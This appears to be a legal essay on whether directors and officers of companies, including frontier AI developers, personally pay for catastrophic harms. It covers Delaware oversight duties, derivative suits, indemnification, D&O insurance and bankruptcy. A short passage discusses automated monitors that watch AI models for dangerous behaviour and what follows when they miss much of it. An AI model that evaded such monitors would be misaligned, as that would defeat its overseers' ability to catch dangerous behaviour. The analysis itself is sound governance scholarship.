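Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects AI to push the law further towards holding companies liable, and thinks managers' personal fault may play only a marginal role in the long term. Traditionally, courts have often held a company liable by finding an employee at fault and attributing that fault to the company. This becomes difficult when the people who build or use an AI system cannot understand or predict what it will do. Petrin would instead ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care.

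The same unpredictability makes it harder to show that a manager breached a duty. Petrin also expects AI systems to become so capable that it may no longer be wise to require a human to make the final decision. Managers would then be stewards who make sure suitable systems and controls are in place but contribute much less to individual decisions.

Courts already tend to focus on the organisation. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. But Petrin finds that, for now, the law expects managers to use their own judgment. In a 2026 case about directors' duties, an Australian court accepted that directors may use AI to help them understand board papers, but not to replace their judgment.

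Petrin does not consider what happens when the company cannot pay. Liability without personal fault makes it easier to establish that a company owes damages, but it does not increase the amount the company can pay, so the limit on deterrence remains.

The argument from unpredictability is also weaker for decisions about safety. Even if nobody can foresee a particular output of an AI system, a person can still decide to skip a test or ignore a warning. Petrin accepts that harm from AI can generally be traced to failures in areas such as design, testing and supervision, and that managers would struggle to defend ignoring harms that have already led to successful lawsuits. A steward could be held personally liable for neglecting the duty to maintain safety controls, and could be penalized before any harm occurs.

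Petrin's prediction about decision-making is harder to rebut. If AI systems take over most of a company's decisions, the threat of personal liability can influence only what managers still control, such as whether to use a system and what safeguards to put around it.

Those who would keep liability on the company can point to other ways to deal with harm that exceeds its assets. Lawmakers can require companies to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. Simkovic's *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* considers these remedies imperfect and argues that they would work better if policymakers knew as much about the risks as the industry does. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that the leading AI developers jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay, with riskier companies paying more, so that each has a reason to monitor the others.

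## Whether existing duties reach a decision to run a catastrophic risk

Compulsory insurance, capital requirements and shared liability among AI developers would all need new laws. Under existing law, the victims and the company itself can bring civil claims against the company's leaders personally, but the two claims have very different requirements.

### Claims by the victims

Under the usual American rule, officers are liable to victims for a company's tort only if they took part in it, which includes ordering or authorising it. If a plant manager tells an engineer to certify a valve that both know is faulty, the victims can sue both of them and the company, but not a chief executive who never heard of the valve.

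Supervision alone rarely makes an officer personally liable, because almost everything in a company happens under some officer's supervision. In *Canter v. Koehring* (1973), the Louisiana Supreme Court required that the company owe the victim a duty of care, that it have delegated that duty to the officer, and that the officer have breached it through personal fault. General administrative responsibility is not enough. An officer who delegates the duty to a competent subordinate is not at fault if the subordinate performs it badly, unless the officer knows or should know about the failure and does nothing.

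Directors can be liable on similar grounds. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a housing association ordered a resident to remove outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. She cut the power to them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally because, on her account, they knew of the danger and controlled the lighting. It also held that courts' deference to business decisions does not excuse directors from the ordinary duty to avoid injuring others.

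Under these rules, victims could probably hold liable whoever decided not to buy the $200 million safety measure in the earlier example. Few companies would delegate a decision of that size, so executives or directors would probably have taken part in it themselves. They can also take part in less expensive decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) describes testimony at a 2026 trial over a fatal listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. An executive testified that the company had found possible contamination in 2011, but that its chief executive at the time stopped further testing and distributed the products. A chief executive who did that would have taken part in the sale, not merely supervised it.

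Proving causation may be harder. Victims must generally show that the wrong more likely than not caused their injury. The safety measure in the example would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so it would prevent half of the disasters that happen without it. On those figures alone, there is exactly a 50 percent chance that skipping the measure caused any given disaster, and the victims need more than 50 percent. Investigators might be able to tell from the wreckage what failed and whether the measure would have prevented it, but a catastrophe can destroy that evidence.

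### How the duty of oversight developed

To recover from its own leaders, a company must show that they breached a duty to it, but not that they took part in injuring anyone. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a business decision in good faith and with reasonable care, and do not second-guess the result. The duty of oversight applies mainly when directors fail to find out about a serious problem or to deal with it.

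The duty is often called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after its employees illegally paid doctors for referring patients. The court had to decide whether a proposed settlement with shareholders was fair. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009), the court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. But the court also thought the shareholders' case was weak, and called their theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law.

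The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which concerned a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Lawyers call the first an information-systems claim and the second a red-flags claim, because it usually depends on warnings the directors ignored. Both claims require that the directors knew they were not doing their job. *Caremark* had suggested it might be enough that they should have known employees were breaking the law.

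*Stone* also classified a breach as disloyalty instead of carelessness, which makes it harder to prove. The classification also makes losing more expensive for a director personally because exculpation clauses do not cover disloyalty, as the lawyer Meson points out in a 2026 article for the blog The D&O Diary. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) explains that these cases usually depend on what a court can infer about the directors' state of mind from outside evidence.

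For years almost no oversight claim succeeded. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed Blue Bell's shareholders to sue its directors over a listeria outbreak that had killed three people. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, describes how the trial judge and the Supreme Court disagreed. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, and its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The trial judge concluded that the shareholders were really complaining that the company's monitoring system had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the board had no food safety committee and heard about the subject only when managers chose to raise it. A board must make a good-faith effort to set up its own system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks.

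The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 Max had killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. After the first crash, in 2018, the board discussed what had happened but decided against an internal investigation. The court let the shareholders' claim go ahead, and the parties settled.

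In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers. An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems within their area of responsibility, and must either deal with red flags or report them to someone more senior. A chief financial officer, but not a head of sales, is therefore responsible for financial reporting systems. The extension matters for decisions about safety because officers usually hear about a danger before the board does.

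### Getting past the board

The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, including its own directors. Shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit must first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. A director who faces a substantial likelihood of liability does not count as impartial. Shareholders must therefore present detailed facts pointing to the directors' bad faith before they can demand evidence from them in the lawsuit, although they can inspect some company records before suing.

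This requirement also protects officers. If only the chief executive behaved badly, the directors can still judge the matter impartially, so they decide whether to sue.

A second Boeing case shows how much difference a reporting system makes. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued thirteen officers and ten of the twelve directors. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the whole case because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile. The same judge had let the 2021 case go ahead.

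By 2024 Boeing had a safety committee, which it had created under the earlier settlement, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders had obtained the board's papers and used 95 pages of their complaint to list supposed red flags found in them. Zurn rejected these for three reasons. Many concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. In some cases, the directors had not learned what a regulator's complaint was about. Other warnings, such as those about debris left inside aircraft, were unrelated to the missing bolts.

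The most revealing warning was that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The directors knew this, and they learned from a 2023 report that the rate had been steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and training staff. A board's knowledge of a violation that managers are trying and failing to fix is therefore not necessarily evidence of bad faith.

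This leniency makes sense because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer warnings if every warning in a board's papers could later support a lawsuit. But it also lets a board protect itself with thorough reporting and a plausible plan, even if the plan does not work. A director who wants to avoid personal liability therefore has more reason to improve the board's paperwork than to pay for an expensive precaution.

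### The claims that reached trial

Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since 1996 in *Oversizing Caremark* and found that courts rarely impose liability, although the fear of it has changed how boards work. No such claim against the directors of a public company seems to have reached trial until July 2025, when Meta's shareholders tried to recover $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders.

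The case arose after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had earlier agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, not to share users' data without their consent. The shareholders argued that Facebook's leaders had let it break that agreement and should repay the fines and other costs that followed. An FTC fine may have been crucial to the court's 2023 decision to let the claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. The defendants replied that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook, and that the company had since invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme.

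The trial opened on 16 July 2025. The parties announced a settlement at the start of the second day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, as DLA Piper (2025) reported. The court has since approved the $190 million payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). That is about 2.4 percent of what the shareholders had asked for. Meta also agreed to reforms, including changes to its whistleblower programme, according to Scott+Scott's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (f/k/a Facebook, Inc.)*, a summary by lawyers for the shareholders. None of the directors had to admit wrongdoing.

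The shareholders would have had to prove bad faith, and they settled for a small fraction of what they sought, so their claim may have been weak. But the defendants may also have been willing to see a large sum paid to avoid testifying. The case is some evidence that an oversight claim can put pressure on senior executives, but it doesn't show whether a court would have ordered them to pay.

The Blue Bell case was the first to complete a trial, in March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors were very likely to win, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper system for reporting red flags. Even if the shareholders win, a penalty that comes so long after the decision does little to deter an executive near retirement.

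### Whose losses count

Damages in a derivative suit compensate the company for its losses, including fines, repairs, lost business and payments to victims. The $190 million in the Meta case was for Meta, not for the users whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained. The 2021 Boeing case led to a $237.5 million payment to Boeing, and the families of those killed in the crashes had to rely on other claims and settlements.

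In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm. The company's loss is $10 billion if courts measure it by what shareholders lose, but $100 billion if they count everything the company owes, including what it cannot pay. Delaware courts have refused to treat deepening a company's insolvency as a wrong in itself, so someone suing for the larger sum would first have to prove that the managers breached a duty and then argue that the unpaid debts were part of the damage.

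The choice between these measures makes little difference to deterrence, because hardly any manager could pay either sum. The salaried manager in the earlier illustration would be deterred by a loss of $9 million if it were certain. The measure of damages matters more when the harm never becomes a loss to the company. If victims cannot trace their injuries to the company, or have no legal claim against it, the company pays them nothing and has nothing to recover from its managers.

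Directors' duties do not even extend to shareholders' losses on their other investments. Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so a catastrophe that damaged the whole economy could cost them far more than their stake in the company that caused it. A 2022 lawsuit claimed that Meta's leaders harmed such investors by considering only Meta's value. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected this argument, according to *Delaware Win for Meta Platforms Inc. Preserving Corporate Law Protections Recognized* (2024), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that represented Meta.

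Some companies, including several AI developers, are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code requires their directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, not the people affected.

In a bankruptcy, control of the company's claim normally passes to a trustee or administrator who acts for the creditors. After a disaster, those creditors would include victims with unpaid claims.

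The bankruptcy of Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, shows how much this can help. Between 2016 and 2021, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly found possible violations at its main laboratory. The board never set up a system for reporting on compliance with FDA rules. Teligent went bankrupt in October 2021, and the administrator took over a claim a shareholder had begun.

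The administrator acted for the company and so did not have to show that the board was biased. The administrator also had managers' emails, which shareholders usually lack. In one email, written before a board meeting that followed the first inspection, the chief scientific officer advised against including a slide about the inspection. McCormick wrote that, given these advantages, "it should be no surprise" that most of the defendants had to face the case.

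McCormick allowed the claim that the directors had no reporting system to go ahead. The claim that they had ignored red flags failed, because managers had chosen what to tell them and the directors may not have understood how serious the problem was. The chief executive and the chief scientific officer still faced a claim for failing to pass on the warnings, but the chief financial officer, who was not responsible for FDA compliance, did not. In June 2026 the remaining defendants asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial. McCormick (2026), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, allowed this only on the question of whether some of the claims were filed too late.

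The procedural obstacle is therefore lower when a disaster ruins the company than when the company survives. But the administrator must still prove that the directors or officers breached a duty to the company, and bankruptcy does not extend that duty to the public.

A merger can have the opposite effect. Shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy sued its leaders after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Another coal company then bought Massey, and the right to sue passed to the buyer. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2017, according to a notice on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

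### Lawful gambles and illegal ones

The duty of oversight is least useful when a board understands a risk and lawfully decides to take it. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued the bank's directors over its enormous losses on subprime mortgages, claiming that the board had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, distinguishing legal compliance from business risk. The court reasoned that it is almost impossible to tell in hindsight whether directors evaluated a business risk properly.

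Liability may still be possible in extreme cases. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. The judge said that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, but that he could imagine an extreme case in which directors acted in bad faith. Zurn also quotes a decision under which a red flag can be a sign that the company is breaking the law or is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma." A shareholder could argue that a 1 percent chance of destroying the company is such a sign.

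Running this risk may be good for shareholders. The $200 million safety measure in the example would save the company only $50 million in expected losses. Zurn explains that directors are not liable for an oversight failure if they believed they were reasonably performing their duties in the shareholders' best interests. A director who rejects the measure can honestly believe that. The business judgment rule would normally also protect a board that bought the measure. Delaware law therefore allows directors to spend the company's money on protecting outsiders but seldom requires it.

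A claim for carelessness is another possible route, but only against officers. An exculpation clause cannot protect an officer from such a claim if it is brought by or on behalf of the company. The company would still have to prove gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. This too is a duty to the company, so an officer who saved it $150 million on average has a strong defence.

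The law treats an illegal gamble differently. In a 2011 decision about Massey, the Court of Chancery found it plausible that the company's leaders had knowingly broken mine-safety laws to cut costs. Leaders who do this are disloyal even if they expect the company to profit, so they cannot defend the gamble as good for shareholders, as they could if it were lawful.

*Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* observes that Delaware courts give directors wide freedom to take business risks but not to risk breaking the law, although either kind of risk can harm society. This makes the courts' job easier, but it leaves legislators and regulators to decide which dangers count. Directors may therefore be free to approve a lawful experiment that could kill thousands but not to allow a paperwork offence.

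In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee sorts corporate bad faith into four kinds: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste of the company's assets. A lawful, well-documented decision to risk outsiders' lives does not fit easily into any of them. Leaders who take that risk for the company's profit are not acting against the company, breaking the law or ignoring their reporting system, and they are saving the company's money rather than wasting it.

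The table applies these cases to a company that skips the $200 million measure and then has a disaster.

| What happened before the disaster | Likely result of the company's claim |
|---|---|
| The board had no system for reporting on a central safety risk covered by regulation | The claim against the directors can go ahead, as in *Marchand* |
| An officer responsible for safety received a clear warning of violations and did not pass it on | The claim against the officer can go ahead, as in the Teligent case, if the company's administrator brings it |
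| The directors knew that the law required the measure and skipped it to save money | The claim can go ahead, as the court's reasoning about Massey suggests |
| The directors knew of violations that managers were trying to fix | The claim probably fails, as in the second Boeing case |
| The directors studied the risk, and no law required the measure | The claim almost certainly fails, as in *Citigroup* |

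### Oversight of AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Lawyers therefore have to reason from oversight cases involving companies that made ice cream, aircraft and medicines.

Meson argues that the duty of oversight applies to important AI systems even though Congress has passed no general AI law. On this view, if an AI system affects a risk that is critical to the company's business or legal compliance, the board must set up a way to monitor it. The argument is persuasive for a bank that uses AI to detect money laundering, because the law already requires the bank to look for it. It is less certain for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Safety is critical to such a company, but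 McCormick notes that the rule in *Marchand* refers to central compliance risks. If no law covers a danger, a court may treat it as a business risk rather than a compliance risk.

New safety statutes could create the missing legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), for example, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer's plan includes testing every new model for the ability to help build biological weapons, skipping the test to release a model sooner would be illegal. Directors who knowingly approved this would be in a similar position to Massey's leaders, and a board with no way of learning whether staff carried out the tests would resemble Blue Bell's.

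But a developer largely writes its own plan under such a statute. If the plan promises only to consider testing, a board can consider it, decide against it and still comply with the law. Fear of personal liability might even lead directors to prefer vague promises. The statute strengthens the duty of oversight only as far as legislators or the company have specified what the company must do.

Shareholders may also have little reason to sue the directors before a disaster. The California statute limits the penalty for a violation to $1 million, and if a regulator discovers the skipped test before anyone is hurt, the company may have lost little more than that and its legal costs. After a disaster, shareholders would have to show that the violation was connected to the harm. They could not do so if the company skipped the test for biological weapons but the model caused harm by attacking computer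 networks.

Deliberate misuse by outsiders creates a further difficulty. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), the Court of Chancery explained in a 2026 case against the directors of B. Riley Financial over a failed investment that the duty of oversight concerns compliance inside the company and does not require directors to detect other people's misconduct. Under the SolarWinds decision, how much effort a company makes to stop criminals from attacking it is similarly a business decision, unless the law requires otherwise. Both cases concern outsiders who harm the company, so they do not settle what happens when criminals use the company's product to harm others. But they suggest that directors of an AI developer would have a good defence if no law required safeguards against that misuse.

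Law professor Pierluigi Matera expects AI to change the evidence in oversight cases more than the legal standard. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) considers companies that use AI to monitor compliance and decide which problems reach the board. If the system misses a problem, the directors have no warning to consciously ignore. They may still be liable if they learn that the system is unreliable and keep relying on it. Signs of unreliability include a falling rate of alerts, or complaints from regulators and whistleblowers about problems the system never reported.

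Matera is mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but the argument also applies to those that develop it. Developers use automated systems to monitor their own models for dangerous behaviour. If tests show that such a monitor misses much of that behaviour, the directors can no longer take an absence of alerts as reassurance. They have to ask what the company is doing about the problem, though they do not have to understand how the monitor works.

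Officers are more exposed than directors because they are closer to these systems. Matera says in *Algorithmic Oversight* that officers responsible for areas such as technology or risk must make sure credible warnings reach the people above them. A head of safety who knows a monitor is failing and hides this from the board to protect a release date could face a claim like the one against Teligent's executives. If the head of safety reports the failure and the board lawfully decides to release the model anyway, the company probably has no claim against the head of safety or the directors.

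## Whether the cost reaches the individual: indemnification and insurance

A court can order a manager to pay damages without the manager losing any money. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) uses the term "nominal liability" for cases in which a director loses or settles and someone else pays. An out-of-pocket payment is one the director makes without being reimbursed.

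Suppose the $10 billion company in the earlier example skips the $200 million safety measure and causes the $100 billion disaster, and a court orders its chief executive to pay $100 million. Whether the chief executive loses that money depends first on who brought the claim.

### What the charter removes

If the company sues, or shareholders sue on its behalf, an exculpation clause in its charter may block the claim. Delaware authorised these clauses in section 102(b)(7) of its Code after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which its Supreme Court ruled against Trans Union's directors for selling the company without properly informing themselves.

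The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. It removes liability only for damages, so a court can still order a board to stop doing something.

Until 2022 only directors could have this protection. Delaware then extended it to the most senior officers, such as the chief executive and chief financial officer, but only against claims that belong to shareholders personally. For example, shareholders may claim that a careless officer let someone buy their shares too cheaply.

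In the example, the clause would defeat a claim for damages against directors who carelessly approved the decision. It would protect the chief executive only if the court accepted that he or she had acted as a director. A bankruptcy trustee who takes over the company's claim is also bound by the clause. Victims' own claims are unaffected, because the clause covers only liability to the company and its shareholders.

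### What the company may pay

Section 145 of the Delaware Code lets a company cover more of a manager's costs when outsiders bring the claim than when the company does. When victims, regulators or prosecutors bring a case, the company may pay the manager's legal costs, settlement, damages and fines. It may do so only if the manager acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served, or at least did not oppose, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the manager must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was illegal. A conviction does not by itself prove that the manager failed this test.

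The test concerns the company's interests, not the public's. A chief executive who lawfully skipped the safety measure could easily pass, because skipping it left the company $150 million better off on average.

The company also usually decides whether the manager met the standard for indemnification, through uninvolved directors, an independent lawyer or a shareholder vote. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, repeat law professor Christopher Stone's warning that companies may in practice reimburse even deliberate crimes. Some offences require little proof of intent, and companies do not have to report these reimbursements to the authorities.

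When the company sues a manager, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company may pay the manager's legal costs but not the damages or settlement, because it would be paying itself. If the court holds the manager liable, the company needs the court's permission to pay even the legal costs.

Companies can also pay a manager's legal costs before a case ends, and many have bound themselves to do so. In return, the manager promises to repay the money if the company turns out not to have been allowed to pay it. Most cases settle without any finding of wrongdoing, so a manager rarely has to repay anything.

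### What insurers pay

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance has three parts. Side A covers directors and officers when the company cannot or will not indemnify them. Side B repays the company when it does indemnify them. Side C covers the company's own liability, usually only for claims by investors in its securities. The three parts often share one coverage limit, so claims against the company can use up money that directors and officers need. Many companies therefore buy a separate Side A policy that only individuals can draw on.

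Side A insurance is the natural source of money for a derivative settlement, because the company is not allowed to pay it. Insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement over Boeing's 737 Max, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Boeing recovered about 1 percent of the more than $20 billion that the crashes had cost it, and the money came from a kind of insurance that companies usually buy themselves.

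Insurers also funded the $190 million settlement over Meta's privacy failures (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, a report carried by KSL, said Mark Zuckerberg and the other defendants had agreed to pay the company, but this described only their nominal liability.

Wagner points out that D&O insurance is unusual because the potential victim, the company, pays the premiums, as if pedestrians bought insurance against careless drivers. The company also buys cover for its managers as a group, so a reckless manager pays no more than a careful one.

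The best-known policy exclusion is for deliberate fraud and crime. It usually applies only after a final court decision, so a defendant who settles keeps the cover. An insurer may also try to cancel a policy because someone lied in the application, which could leave directors who knew nothing about the lie without cover. Modern policies often protect these directors by treating each person's knowledge separately.

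Exclusions for bodily injury and pollution matter more in a disaster, because D&O policies usually leave such claims to general liability or environmental insurance. Many D&O policies still cover shareholder claims over the resulting financial loss to the company. This would explain why D&O insurers paid for a Boeing settlement that arose from the deaths of 346 people in crashes of its planes. If relatives had sued a Boeing executive for causing those deaths, any insurance payment would probably have had to come from another policy.

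The table shows who could pay the $100 million while the company is still solvent.

| Successful claim | Charter clause | Company | D&O insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By victims, for their injuries | No effect | May pay if the manager acted in good faith | Usually excluded, but general liability insurance may pay |
| By the company, for a director's carelessness | Removes the damages | Nothing to pay except legal costs | Nothing to pay except legal costs |
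| By the company, for an officer's gross negligence | No effect | May pay only legal costs | Pays up to the limit |
| By the company, for deliberate wrongdoing | No effect | May pay only legal costs | Usually pays a settlement, but not after a final finding of deliberate wrongdoing |

### How often directors have paid

Black and colleagues searched for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Court records do not show who paid, so they interviewed senior partners at 24 law firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers. They also questioned insurers, brokers, pension funds and officials, and followed up leads from court decisions and the press.

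They found 13 cases. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits between 1991 and 2004 alone, and 1,754 of those had settled by the end of that period. Ten of the 13 cases concerned failures of oversight, and the other three involved self-dealing, a breach of loyalty, or directors improperly changing the terms of their own stock options.

Outside directors were just as unlikely to lose money through trials. Black and colleagues found five derivative suits for damages against outside directors that went to judgment. Shareholders won two, and the directors paid nothing in either. Only *Van Gorkom*, which shareholders had brought on their own behalf, led to personal payments after a trial.

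Even in the Trans Union case, the directors paid little. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which Trans Union's insurance covered $10 million. The family that controlled the company's buyer paid the rest, but asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The former chief executive made the donation for several directors who could not easily afford it.

The largest payments followed frauds at the telecommunications company WorldCom and the energy company Enron. Twelve outside directors of WorldCom paid $24.75 million, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million to investors. Some Enron directors also contributed to a $1.5 million settlement over employees' pensions. Cheffins and Black (2006), in *Outside Director Liability Across Countries*, explain that most of the WorldCom directors paid 20 percent of their combined net worth, while the Enron directors paid 10 percent of what they had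 earned by selling shares at inflated prices.

WorldCom's directors paid an average of about $2 million each. In the earlier illustration, a salaried manager with a 0.01 percent share would buy the safety measure if he were certain to lose $3 million after a disaster. The WorldCom payments were therefore not trivial as a deterrent, but a director who expected to have to pay as the WorldCom board did would have greatly overestimated the risk.

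Cheffins and Black studied the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia, Canada, France and Japan, and found that the risk of directors paying personally was "present but very small" in all of them. American directors are often sued but have strong insurance. Suits are rare in the other countries, partly because the loser commonly pays the winner's legal costs. In all these countries, directors are most at risk when a public body cares more about making an example of them than about recovering the most money. The lead plaintiffs against WorldCom and Enron were a state pension fund and a public university.

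This evidence is less informative about chief executives, because Black and colleagues excluded anyone who had been a manager during the wrongdoing, such as the founder of Symbol Technologies, who paid $4 million in 2004. A former chief executive paid most of the $2 million that four people connected with Independent Energy Holdings contributed to a settlement. The search covered claims by investors, creditors and employees with pensions, but not claims by people injured in accidents.

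Later evidence points the same way, though no search of similar depth seems to have followed. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, in *How protective is D & O insurance in securities class actions?*, examined who pays the settlements in these cases, including individual officers, and found the insurance "quite protective". The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, in *Expectations for Board Oversight*, says independent directors have paid personally only once in a suit for breach of duty. That count is too low, because Black and colleagues had already found that outside directors of Fuqua Industries paid part of a settlement after their insurer went bankrupt.

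Derivative settlements have grown. Cooley's *Recent Trends in Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (2024) cites a study that counted 29 settlements above $50 million between 2005 and 2023, 16 of them after the start of 2020. Larger settlements come closer to the insurance limit, but they do not necessarily mean that directors pay more themselves, as the Boeing and Meta cases show.

### What changes when the company fails

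A company's promise of indemnification is worth little once the company cannot pay its debts. After the $100 billion disaster, the chief executive would join the victims and other creditors in claiming a share of at most $10 billion. Even if the court treated them all equally, each would receive at most 10 cents per dollar claimed, so a $100 million claim would yield no more than $10 million.

The US Bankruptcy Code can leave the chief executive with even less. If the company and the chief executive owe victims the same damages, the court must reject the executive's claim for reimbursement while it is uncertain what the executive will have to pay. If the damages are for losses on the company's shares, the claim for reimbursement ranks behind ordinary creditors' claims.

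Insurance for individuals then becomes their main protection. Wagner reports that large German companies buy limits of €500 million or more. A $500 million limit would equal half a percent of the harm in the example, and it would also have to cover legal fees for every director and officer involved. Most D&O policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so later claims are covered only if the failing company has bought an extension.

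When victims sue the chief executive for their injuries, the D&O policy's bodily injury exclusion applies. General liability policies often cover executives as well as the company, but claims against the company would quickly exhaust the limit. The company could not pay the indemnity either, so a large part of the $100 million could fall on the chief executive.

Bankruptcy could also protect a company's owners and managers from personal liability. Some courts approved reorganisation plans that cancelled victims' claims against them, even without the victims' agreement, if they contributed money to the plan. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow this.

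Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, who owned the company and had served on its board, took about $11 billion out of it in the years before its bankruptcy. They offered to return up to $6 billion over time if the bankruptcy plan also ended claims against them, including those of victims who objected.

The ruling left several ways to obtain a release. Victims can still agree to one, although the Supreme Court did not decide what counts as agreement. A special provision of the Bankruptcy Code allows similar protection in asbestos cases. The bankrupt company can also settle its own claims against its managers. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge approved a new Purdue plan. Under it, the Sacklers would pay up to $6.5 billion, but people who refuse to release them would keep their right to sue.

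After the ruling, a deal with most victims no longer protects the leaders of a ruined company from the rest. This strengthens the threat of personal liability, but only for people who are already legally liable to victims. The Sacklers were also worth suing because they had taken their money out before the company failed, unlike a founder whose wealth is still in the company's shares.

If victims win a judgment that no one else pays, the chief executive can file for personal bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can cancel damages for ordinary negligence, but not for a wilful and malicious injury.

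### Whether failure leaves executives more exposed

Limited company assets arguably make executives easier targets. Of the ten oversight cases Black and colleagues found, only *Van Gorkom* involved a solvent company. Plaintiffs have little reason to pursue directors when the company can pay. Directors lose their indemnity if the company fails, and a trustee with no loyalty to them may take control of the company's claims.

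On the other hand, a company's failure gives plaintiffs a strong reason to settle for the insurance money. Cheffins, Black and Klausner (2005), in *Outside Directors, Liability Risk and Corporate Governance*, explain that the directors' legal fees for a trial and any appeal would come out of that money. If the plaintiffs proved deliberate wrongdoing, the insurer could refuse to pay anything. Directors want to settle for the same reason, and insurers usually agree.

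A hypothetical case shows how much the defendants' wealth matters. Suppose $300 million of insurance remains, a trial and appeal would use up $60 million of it, and the plaintiffs have a 60 percent chance of winning $1 billion. If the defendants have $40 million between them, the plaintiffs could collect $280 million if they won. A trial is therefore worth $168 million to them (60 percent of $280 million), so they do much better by settling for the $300 million in insurance.

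Now suppose one defendant is a founder with $2 billion in assets outside the company. The plaintiffs could collect the full $1 billion, so a trial is worth $600 million to them. They can credibly demand $300 million from the founder on top of the insurance.

Black and colleagues call it a "perfect storm" when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, the legal claim is unusually strong, and the people most to blame are rich. They thought this was rare. A catastrophe would almost guarantee the first two conditions, but not the other two. Payments came most often from claims under a securities law that makes directors liable for false statements in a share offering unless they can show that they took proper care. No law so favourable to plaintiffs applies to a board that lawfully exposed outsiders to a risk.

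Executives are therefore more exposed than usual when their company fails, but their usual exposure is very low. The increase is greatest for founders with money outside the company and for executives who took part in causing injuries that their D&O policy excludes. A salaried executive with a good Side A policy will most likely still settle within the insurance limit. Public anger could change that, because a state or pension fund that wants to punish someone may refuse the insurance money even when accepting it would recover more.

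### Forbidding the company to pay

If payments by others weaken deterrence, lawmakers could forbid them. Mullin and Snyder built an economic model to test whether lawmakers should. In the model, a crime benefits the company, which has to pay an employee to commit it. The state sometimes fails to catch guilty companies and sometimes punishes innocent ones. The company is risk-neutral, but the employee is risk-averse.

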